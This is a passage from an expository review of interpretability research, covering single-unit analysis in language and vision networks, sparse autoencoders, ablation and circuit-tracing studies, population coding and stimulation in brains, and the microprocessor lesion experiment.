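Describing the strongest responses would be enough for many purposes if the weaker ones had little effect on the network. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, tested this in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each word, or piece of a word, to a few groups of units called experts. When they kept the strongest 7.8 percent of the activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero, the model's error in predicting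 text rose by only 2.9 percent.

Tigges and colleagues also judged whether a unit has one meaning by its function, rather than by whether the texts that excite it are similar. They traced which earlier parts of the model drive the unit and which later parts use its output, then grouped activations with the same function into "modes". Most units had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. They accept that some units really are polysemantic. For example, one unit for Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

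AI agents then wrote a description of each unit, and other tests measured how useful the descriptions were. Using only the description, a model could distinguish passages that excited the unit from random text with 95 percent accuracy, but this is an easy test. Simulating the unit's strong activations word by word was harder. When the researchers switched a unit off and replaced its strong activations with simulated ones, they repaired 73 percent of the damage that such a replacement could repair. The descriptions also helped the agents do activation maximization with text instead of images, by writing new passages that excited units more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

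According to Tigges and colleagues, units have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Many of the responses that people failed to predict in the experiments on image networks may therefore hardly matter, which makes those results look less damaging. But the problem remains, because accuracy in the test by Zimmermann and colleagues had already dropped sharply at the 99th percentile, well within the range that Tigges and colleagues consider influential. The two studies used very different networks and methods, however.

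The result also comes from one model, and weak activations seem to matter more in others. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many units each of 23 open models needs to keep for every token to limit the rise in its error to 2.9 percent. Seventeen were dense models, which use all their units for every token. In the Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needed 37.9 percent of its units and the largest 21.5 percent. A description of only the top few percent of a unit's activations would therefore miss many that a dense model relies on.

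The share fell as models got larger in all four dense families, which fits Cammarata's view that units in larger models are more specialized. But the larger models had so many more units that the number needed per token still rose, from about 14,000 to 286,000 in Gemma 3. In the model that Tigges and colleagues used, the share was about 18 percent under the same rule when inneratom-ai included an always-active expert that the original test had left untouched.

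Some of the apparent selectivity in mixture-of-experts models may come from how the model sorts tokens. A component called the router decides which expert receives each token, so a unit in an expert for numbers would process little else. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the units looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai didn't repeat this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

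### One output for unrelated inputs

Labels based on what excites a unit leave out its effect on the rest of the network. Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic in November. The paper reconsiders three common objections to studying single units: that units respond to unrelated inputs, that a concept's representation changes from layer to layer, and that facts are spread over many units.

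A unit of the kind they studied always adds the same list of numbers, w, to the signal that runs through the model, multiplied by its current activation a:

contribution = a × w

The activation depends on the text, but w stays fixed after training. Shone and Dunlap interpreted w with a tool called the J-lens and tested their interpretations by switching units off or moving their output to other layers.

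One unit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to both a question about a password-cracking tool and a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. The tool is called John the Ripper, and the unit pushes the output toward "John" in both cases, although its inputs appear to mix computer security with the Bible. An automatic description of what activates the unit didn't mention John.

Shone and Dunlap found that a unit added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is good evidence that polysemantic inputs need not lead to confused outputs. The figure is a share of cases, so it can't be compared directly with Cammarata's share of poles. It also describes what a unit adds, while a preferred stimulus is meant to show what activates the unit. Someone who knows that a unit adds "John" still has to learn about both the password tool and the Gospel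 to predict when it will be active.

They also found that a unit's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they selected units by both their inputs and their outputs and used them to detect harmful text. The units generally did better than searches for keywords or similar text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The units' labels were therefore useful, but left out information that training could find.

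### Reading directions with sparse autoencoders

If single neurons do mix unrelated features, researchers can look for directions in activation space instead. In 2023, this seemed the obvious choice for language models. Anthropic (2023) argued from a study of a small one-layer model that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. A person rated the interpretability of the model's neurons from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0 because the rater could not form any hypothesis about it, while the median feature from a sparse autoencoder scored 12.

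A sparse autoencoder receives the activations x of one layer and rewrites them as a sum of directions, each multiplied by a feature's strength:

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

None of the strengths can be negative. Training adjusts the directions and the rules for calculating the strengths so as to minimize

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the error in the rewritten activations, and the second is a penalty that keeps most strengths at zero.

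In the two-unit example, a cat gives x = (0.87, 0.5). An autoencoder with a cat direction can rewrite this exactly with one feature of strength 1. If its directions were the two units instead, it would need strengths of 0.87 and 0.5, and the penalty would apply to their sum, 1.37. The penalty therefore favours the cat direction, as long as cats often appear without the other features. The researcher doesn't have to know in advance that cats are one of the things the network stores.

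*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applies the method to the early layers of the network that contains 4e:55. Researchers already knew the network's curve detectors well, and *Curve Detectors* (2020) had concluded that these units have no meaningful second function and together cover every orientation of a curve. But the autoencoder found more curve detectors that filled gaps between the known ones. It also separated some polysemantic units into features that were easier to interpret.

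The missing detectors are useful evidence because researchers knew what to look for. If a layer detects curves at some angles, it makes sense for it to detect them at the angles in between, so the new features were not just images that happened to look alike. They also show that even very clear units can give an incomplete list of what a layer detects, because perfect visualizations of every curve unit would still miss the features that exist only as combinations of units.

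Autoencoders do not settle whether unit 4e:55 mixes two concepts. The penalty rewards features that are rarely active together, and cats and cars rarely appear in the same photograph, so an autoencoder might return a separate feature for each even if later units respond to the V shape whether it comes from a cat or a car. In that case, the two features would describe the photographs better than they describe the network's calculation. The researcher also chooses the number of features, and with a larger number an autoencoder may split one concept into several. Cammarata's main objection is that this approach studies an approximation of the network rather than the network itself.

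The advantage of autoencoder features over single units also varies between networks. Yamauchi and colleagues found that autoencoder features were better targets in vision transformers but not in convolutional networks. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the units of language models were as sparse a set of features as those of sparse autoencoders, and they used the units to trace circuits. This weakens the case for always using an autoencoder, since sparsity was one of the main reasons to prefer them, but a few active units can still be harder to label than a few active features.

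### Mixed responses in brains

Neuroscientists face the same puzzle. In a 2026 study of object and texture tuning in the visual cortex, single cells responded to a centipede, a truck and a bridge. These are unrelated kinds of things, but they are all long and horizontal, with a row of supports underneath. Such a cell may be detecting that shape, and an experimenter could check by showing it a comb or a row of columns, just as the pool table was used to check the V shape.

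Shape can't explain every mixture. The concept cell that responded to both an aeroplane and Leslie Nielsen probably did so because a film links the two. Such a grouping reflects what a person has learned, so it may look arbitrary to an experimenter who doesn't know the film.

Even a cell with one clear preferred stimulus can be ambiguous on its own. Suppose a cell responds most to a vertical line, and its response falls to 88 percent of the maximum if the line tilts by 10 degrees to either side. The cell's firing can't show which way the line is tilted. A second cell that prefers lines tilted 40 degrees to the right resolves this, if its tuning curve has the same shape:

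| Line | First cell | Second cell |
|---|---|---|
| Tilted 10° to the left | 88% | 4% |
| Tilted 10° to the right | 88% | 32% |

Neuroscientists call this population coding, in which the pattern across many cells carries information that no single cell does. In the 1980s, Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues used it to predict the direction of a monkey's arm movements from cells in the motor cortex. Each cell had a preferred direction, the equivalent of a preferred stimulus, but fired for a broad range of directions. The researchers weighted each cell's preferred direction by how much its firing had changed, and the sum pointed close to the actual movement. The method depended on these preferred directions, but used each one only as part of the sum.

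Population coding and superposition both require an observer to read several cells or units together. In population coding, each motor cell fires for neighbouring directions, so its broad response is easy to describe, whereas in superposition a single unit would respond to unconnected things. The additional curve detectors in InceptionV1 are more like the motor cells, because they lie between neighbouring angles.

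Mixed responses can also be useful. In 2013, Mattia Rigotti and colleagues argued this from recordings in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys, where many cells respond to combinations of an object and the current task. For example, an animal might have to press a lever for object A in task 1 and object B in task 2, but not for the other two combinations. If some cells respond only to the object and others only to the task, no weighted sum of their activity can control the lever through a threshold. The sums for the two combinations that require a press have the same total as the sums for the two that don't, so the first two can't both be above the threshold while the other two are below it. A weighted sum is enough if one cell fires only for object A in task 1 and another only for object B in task 2. An experimenter who tested such cells only with pictures in a single task would record their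 response to one object and miss that it depends on the task.

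## What an artificial neuron contributes to the network's behaviour

A unit may respond to cats even though the network doesn't use it to recognize them. Later layers may give its signal almost no weight, or other units may supply the same information. Researchers test this by changing the unit's activation, most simply through ablation, and measuring the effect on the output.

### Switching off selective units

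In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) tested whether the units that respond most selectively are also the most important. They used three networks: a small one for handwritten digits, an 11-layer one for small photographs in ten categories (CIFAR-10) and a 50-layer ImageNet classifier. They ablated units by holding their activation at zero for every image, then measured how much worse the network classified new images.

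For each unit they also calculated a selectivity index, modelled on one that neuroscientists use:

selectivity = (μ_best − μ_rest) ÷ (μ_best + μ_rest)

Here μ_best is the unit's average activation for the category that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all other categories. With averages of 0.9 and 0.1, the index is (0.9 − 0.1)/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8. The index is 1 for a unit that responds to only one category and 0 for a unit that responds equally to all.

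Morcos and colleagues ablated units and found little evidence that more selective units contribute more to a network's performance. In the digit network, the correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so ablating more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of this negative relation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relation. In the ImageNet network, ablating selective units was no more harmful than ablating others. The researchers warned that activation maximization and other methods that focus on highly selective units "may be misleading".

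However, the index measures something narrower than what visualizations usually show. Suppose a unit has an activation of 1 for each of five animal categories and 0 for each of five kinds of vehicle. It separates animals from vehicles perfectly, but its index is only 0.38 because μ_rest is 4/9. In *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* (2018), Morcos and Barrett summarize the result by saying that "cat neurons" are no more important than confusing ones. By this index, a unit that detects fur would count as fairly confusing, although a picture of fur describes it well. A second measure, which also counts information about several categories, led to similar results. But Morcos and colleagues did not measure selectivity for features such as fur or curves, and they acknowledge that their findings may not apply to it.

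### Damage to particular categories

An average over all categories can also hide a large effect on one of them. If a network distinguishes 365 kinds of place and its accuracy for one kind falls by 50 percentage points, its overall accuracy falls by 50/365, or about 0.14 percentage points.

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) ablated a unit that responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Ablating a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy for the "waterfall" category by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, ablation caused a drop of over 10 points in at least one category. A unit's selectivity index was a poor predictor of the drop in overall accuracy, but it predicted the drop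 in the worst-affected category fairly well.

Looking only at the worst of 365 categories exaggerates the typical effect, since some categories will do badly by chance. But chance doesn't explain why the three categories most damaged by removing the waterfall unit were waterfalls, fountains and hot springs. In these cases, the pictures that excited the unit also indicated what the network would get wrong without it.

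Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, avoided this selection problem by ranking units on one set of images and measuring the damage on another. They tested how well a different place classifier could tell ski resorts from everything else. An updated version of Network Dissection labelled the four most important of the 512 units in the classifier's last convolutional layer as detectors of snow, mountains, houses and trees.

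| Units left in the layer | Accuracy at telling ski resorts from other places | Accuracy across all 365 categories |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All except the 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| All except the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| None (guessing) | 50% | 0.27% |

The fourth row shows that 20 units are nearly sufficient for this one decision, as well as necessary. Other categories gave similar results, each with its own set of 20. The units that best matched a human concept tended to be important for many categories, while those important for only one were harder to interpret. This helps reconcile the results with those of Morcos and colleagues, because a clear snow detector contributes to several kinds of place and so doesn't score highly for selectivity.

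Ablation can help a network as well as damage it. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that removing a tenth or a quarter of a layer's channels in another classifier made it better at recognizing some categories. In an average over all categories, such gains partly cancel the losses in others.

Bau and colleagues also changed units in a network that generates pictures. These units act before the picture exists, so they can't be detecting objects in it. Switching off 20 units associated with trees removed more than half of the tree pixels from pictures of churches, and the network filled in the parts of the buildings that the trees had covered. Switching on 20 door units added a door where a window had been, but not in the sky or on a tree. A unit's effect therefore depends on what the other units are doing, which a label such as "door" doesn't describe.

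### Units that can replace one another

Ablating one unit at a time underestimates the units' contributions when two of them do the same job. Suppose either of two units is enough for a network to score 100 points in a game. Removing only one leaves the score unchanged, so each seems useless, but removing both reduces the score to 0.

The Shapley value solves this problem with a method from game theory for dividing a result fairly among the members of a group. Researchers switch on the units one at a time in a random order and record how much each one raises the score. A unit's value is the average of these increases over many random orders. In the example, whichever unit comes first adds 100 and the other adds nothing, so each has a value of 50.

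Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, compared the two approaches in a tiny network that plays the arcade game *Space Invaders*. The network scored 337 points on average, against 148 for random moves. Removing one particular unit had almost no effect. Yet cutting only that unit's connection to itself did more harm than cutting any other connection. A unit that sends the wrong signals can evidently do more damage than a missing one. Shapley values estimated from 1,000 random orders showed that this unit was the most important in the network.

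The number of possible combinations doubles with every additional unit, so nobody can test them all in a large network, and even sampling them takes a lot of computation. A single ablation that has no effect is weak evidence that the unit is unimportant. A large and specific effect, such as the one on waterfalls, is much stronger evidence that the network uses the unit.

### Training a network to be less selective

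Ablation damages a network that has learned to rely on the missing unit. It can't show whether the network needed to learn such a unit at all. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, tested this by making the average selectivity index part of what the network minimizes in training:

training goal = classification error − α × average selectivity

A negative α discourages selective units and a positive α encourages them. In a network trained on small photographs in 200 categories, discouraging selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2 percent. In another, trained on CIFAR-10, selectivity could fall by a factor of 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about 2 percent. Encouraging selectivity even slightly made the networks worse.

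Leavitt and Morcos checked whether the selectivity had moved from single units to combinations of units, and found that it had fallen there too. An image classifier can thus work well with few units that favour one category. But a network trained to limit selectivity has to learn another solution, so the experiment doesn't show that an ordinary network doesn't use its selective units. The training also penalized only selectivity for categories, so the network could still have units that clearly detect features such as snow or fur.

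*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) partly explains why networks develop selective units even if they are unnecessary. In ImageNet classifiers followed through training, selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the training images. It then fell in the early and middle layers over the next three to five passes, but stayed high in the last layers. Suppressing selectivity from the start made the trained network less accurate, while suppressing it from the fifth pass onwards made little difference.

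Ablating selective units in the early and middle layers did more harm at the beginning of training than later, although the effect was clear in only two of the three groups of layers. At every stage of training, ablating random units in these layers did more harm than ablating selective ones. In the last layers, selective units were more important than random ones throughout training. Ranadive and colleagues conclude that the selective units in earlier layers are remnants of a crude first solution. If they are right, a clear visualization of such a unit may show something that the network used early in training but no longer needs.

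### A prediction from an activation atlas

If units rarely work alone, it makes sense to visualize the combinations in which they are active. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) presents a way to do this and compares the units to letters, which are easier to understand when one sees the words they form. An atlas of one layer in InceptionV1 takes four steps:

1. Run a million ImageNet photographs through the network. For each, record the activations of all the layer's channels at one random position. In a layer with 512 channels, this gives a list of 512 numbers.
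2. Place the lists on a flat map, with similar ones close together.
3. Lay a grid over the map and average the lists in each cell.
4. For each cell, use gradient ascent to build an image that produces a similar combination of activations.

The atlas also shows which category each cell supports most. To estimate this, the method multiplies each activation by the gradient of a category's score and adds up the results, much as Grad-CAM does. For the category "fireboat", a middle layer had cells that showed windows, cranes and water. The cells with windows supported "streetcar" more strongly than "fireboat", so the network seemed to rely on the water to distinguish fireboats from streetcars.

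In a similar comparison of frying pans and woks, the atlas unexpectedly showed that noodles, as well as the shape of the pan, supported the answer "wok". This suggested that noodles alone might change the network's answer. OpenAI, which developed the method with researchers at Google, reports that adding noodles to the corner of a picture of a frying pan changed the network's answer 45 percent of the time. Another atlas led to the discovery that adding a picture of a baseball could change the answer from "grey whale" to "great white shark". Some attacks that people designed this way worked up to 93 percent of the time.

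These results are better evidence than a recognizable picture, because the prediction could have failed. They also reveal a specific fault in the network's use of noodles, which often appear with woks but don't make a pan a wok. However, the experiment changed the photograph and not the units, so it confirms that the network uses noodles but doesn't show which units carry that information. Adding other foods to the same corner would show how much of the effect is specific to noodles. The atlas can also miss combinations, because it includes only those that occur in the sampled photographs and averages together any that fall into the same cell.

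### Tracing a circuit through a language model

A circuit is a set of units, with the connections between them, that produces a particular behaviour. Arora and colleagues looked for the circuits that make verbs agree with their subjects in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model. After "The parents", the model should give "are" a higher score than "is". They call the difference between the two scores m and use it to judge a circuit in two ways:

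faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) ÷ (m_full − m_none)

completeness = (m_rest − m_none) ÷ (m_full − m_none)

Ablation here means replacing an activation with its average over many sentences. The full model gives m_full. Ablating everything outside the circuit gives m_circuit, ablating the circuit itself gives m_rest, and ablating everything gives m_none. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it is enough to produce the behaviour, and a completeness of 0, because none of the behaviour remains without it.

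Suppose the full model scores the right verb 4 points above the wrong one, and this margin is 3.8 for the circuit alone, 0.4 for the rest of the model, and 0 for a fully ablated model. The faithfulness is then 0.95 and the completeness 0.1. If other units could replace those in the circuit, the rest of the model would still score the right verb higher, and the completeness would be high. Completeness therefore reveals redundancy that ablating single units misses.

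Testing every set of units is impossible, so Arora and colleagues estimated each unit's contribution with a gradient. They compared pairs such as "The parents" and "The parent" and calculated

contribution = change in the unit's activation × gradient of m

To make the gradient more reliable, they computed it on a version of the model that replaces its nonlinear steps with linear approximations for the sentence being analysed. They then put the units with the largest contributions into the circuit and tested it in the original model.

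About 200 units were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures, counting a unit once for each word at which the circuit uses it. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features need about as many features. Earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders partly because they used a layer's output, where the units' contributions have already been added together, instead of the units themselves. When Arora and colleagues did the same, they needed circuits about 100 times larger.

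A small circuit can still be hard to understand. To test whether they could interpret one, Arora and colleagues asked a version of the model trained for conversation for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 units with a large influence on the answer and picked out 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed meaningful. These formed six groups, including units for Texas, for capitals and for saying "Austin". Multiplying a group's activations by a chosen number changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. When the researchers suppressed the Texas group, for example, the model named the capital of another state.

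Arora and colleagues also changed a single unit that responds when a text is about to name a state capital. Changing it could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions. This is a clear example of a unit whose description matches its effect. But the other 234 units in the Dallas circuit also influenced the answer, and the researchers acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many units for a person to interpret easily.

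### Stimulating selective sites in the brain

Neuroscientists can test the importance of brain cells by stimulating them as well as by removing tissue. They pass a weak current through an electrode and watch how perception changes. *Playing the electric light orchestra*, a review of such experiments, describes an area of the monkey's brain where cells respond to particular directions of motion. Stimulating a site there shifted the monkeys' judgements towards the direction its cells responded to most. Arash Afraz and colleagues found a similar effect for faces. Their monkeys had to decide whether a blurred or noisy picture showed a face, and stimulating face-selective sites in the inferior temporal cortex made them choose "face" more often.

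People can describe what they see during stimulation. *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing* reports an experiment in which patients with implanted electrodes looked at a person's face while researchers stimulated 52 sites, 24 of them face-selective, in the fusiform area on the underside of the brain. Patients reported distortions of the face only when the current was real, and only at some of the face-selective sites. The researchers describe these reports as anecdotal because they had little time and couldn't run a controlled experiment at the bedside.

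In a few patients, selectivity matched the effect of stimulation very closely. *Intracerebral Electrophysiological Recordings to Understand the Neural Basis of Human Face Recognition* describes a patient with 137 recording contacts. Stimulating two of them made a face the patient had seen earlier seem to reappear, and one of the two responded to faces far more strongly than any other contact. Selectivity seems to be a better guide to importance here than in the experiments of Morcos and colleagues. But these cases were chosen for the review because stimulation had an effect, and in the study of 52 sites, stimulating some selective sites had none.

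A current also affects many cells at once, and its effects spread. *Bidirectional and Cross-Hemispheric Modulations of Face-Selective Neural Activity Induced by Electrical Stimulation* reports that, in one patient, stimulating any of four face-selective regions made distant regions, including some in the other half of the brain, less selective for faces. A change in what a patient sees may therefore come partly from cells far from the electrode.

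Shahbazi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptography unveils the causal contribution of inferior temporal cortex to visual perception*, found a way to picture the effect of stimulation. They used light to activate cells in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys trained to report the stimulation. Using machine learning, they then altered the picture on the screen until the monkeys often reported stimulation when there was none. The altered picture presumably resembles what the monkey sees during stimulation. It shows how the cells' activity affects perception, whereas a preferred stimulus shows what excites the cells.

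### Lesions in a microprocessor

Nobody fully understands how a brain works, so it is hard to tell whether such experiments lead to the right explanation. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the methods on a chip that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502, which was used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an early Atari games console. They simulated all 3,510 of its transistors, the small switches that do its calculations, and treated three games as its behaviours: *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

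"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment that removed one transistor at a time from a simulated chip and checked whether each of three video games still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 were necessary for some games but not others. These transistors perform simple operations, such as part of an addition, that one game needs when it starts and another doesn't, though a neuroscientist might wrongly conclude from the results that the chip contains *Donkey Kong* transistors.

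Jonas and Kording also plotted how often transistors switched on against the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen. A few had strong tuning curves, some with a single peak like those of cells in the visual cortex. But none of the five they show had a direct role in setting the pixel's brightness. Their activity probably varied with the stage of the game, as did the brightness of the screen.

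The tuning result is a reason for caution when inferring a unit's function from its preferred stimuli, and the lesion result is a reason for the same caution with ablation. A part can be necessary for a behaviour without having a function specific to it. Removing a unit might in principle harm the network's performance on the category "bedroom" even if the unit, like the supposed *Donkey Kong* transistors, has no function specific to that category.

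Some neuroscientists consider the chip an unfair test. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, Terrence Sejnowski calls the comparison "provocative, but misleading". Brains vary in their responses, change as they learn, and contain circuits that can take over from damaged ones. They evolved over millions of years, while a small team designed the chip. In the brain, Sejnowski says, "the software is the hardware", whereas a processor runs any program on the same hardware.

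Jonas and Kording accept that generalizing from chips to brains requires care, but argue that most of the differences ought to make the chip easier to understand, since it has one type of transistor, no randomness and no parts that the experimenter can't reach. Their argument is convincing for randomness and access, but less so for the chip's separation of hardware and software. The chip's designers made its adders for every program, so no transistor could have been specific to *Donkey Kong*. Training adjusts a neural network's weights for a particular task, which makes specialized units much more likely.

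The ablation experiments on place classifiers also had two advantages over the test on the chip. They compared 365 categories instead of three games, and the categories that the network classified less accurately without a unit often matched what that unit responded to. This match would probably not occur if the unit were necessary for those categories only by coincidence, as a transistor could be for *Donkey Kong*.

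Jonas and Kording suggest that lesioning the chip would have been more informative if they could have made it repeat a single operation, such as one addition. Neuroscientists can rarely isolate one operation in a brain. The verb test comes closer to isolating one in a language model, since the two sentences in each pair differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural.
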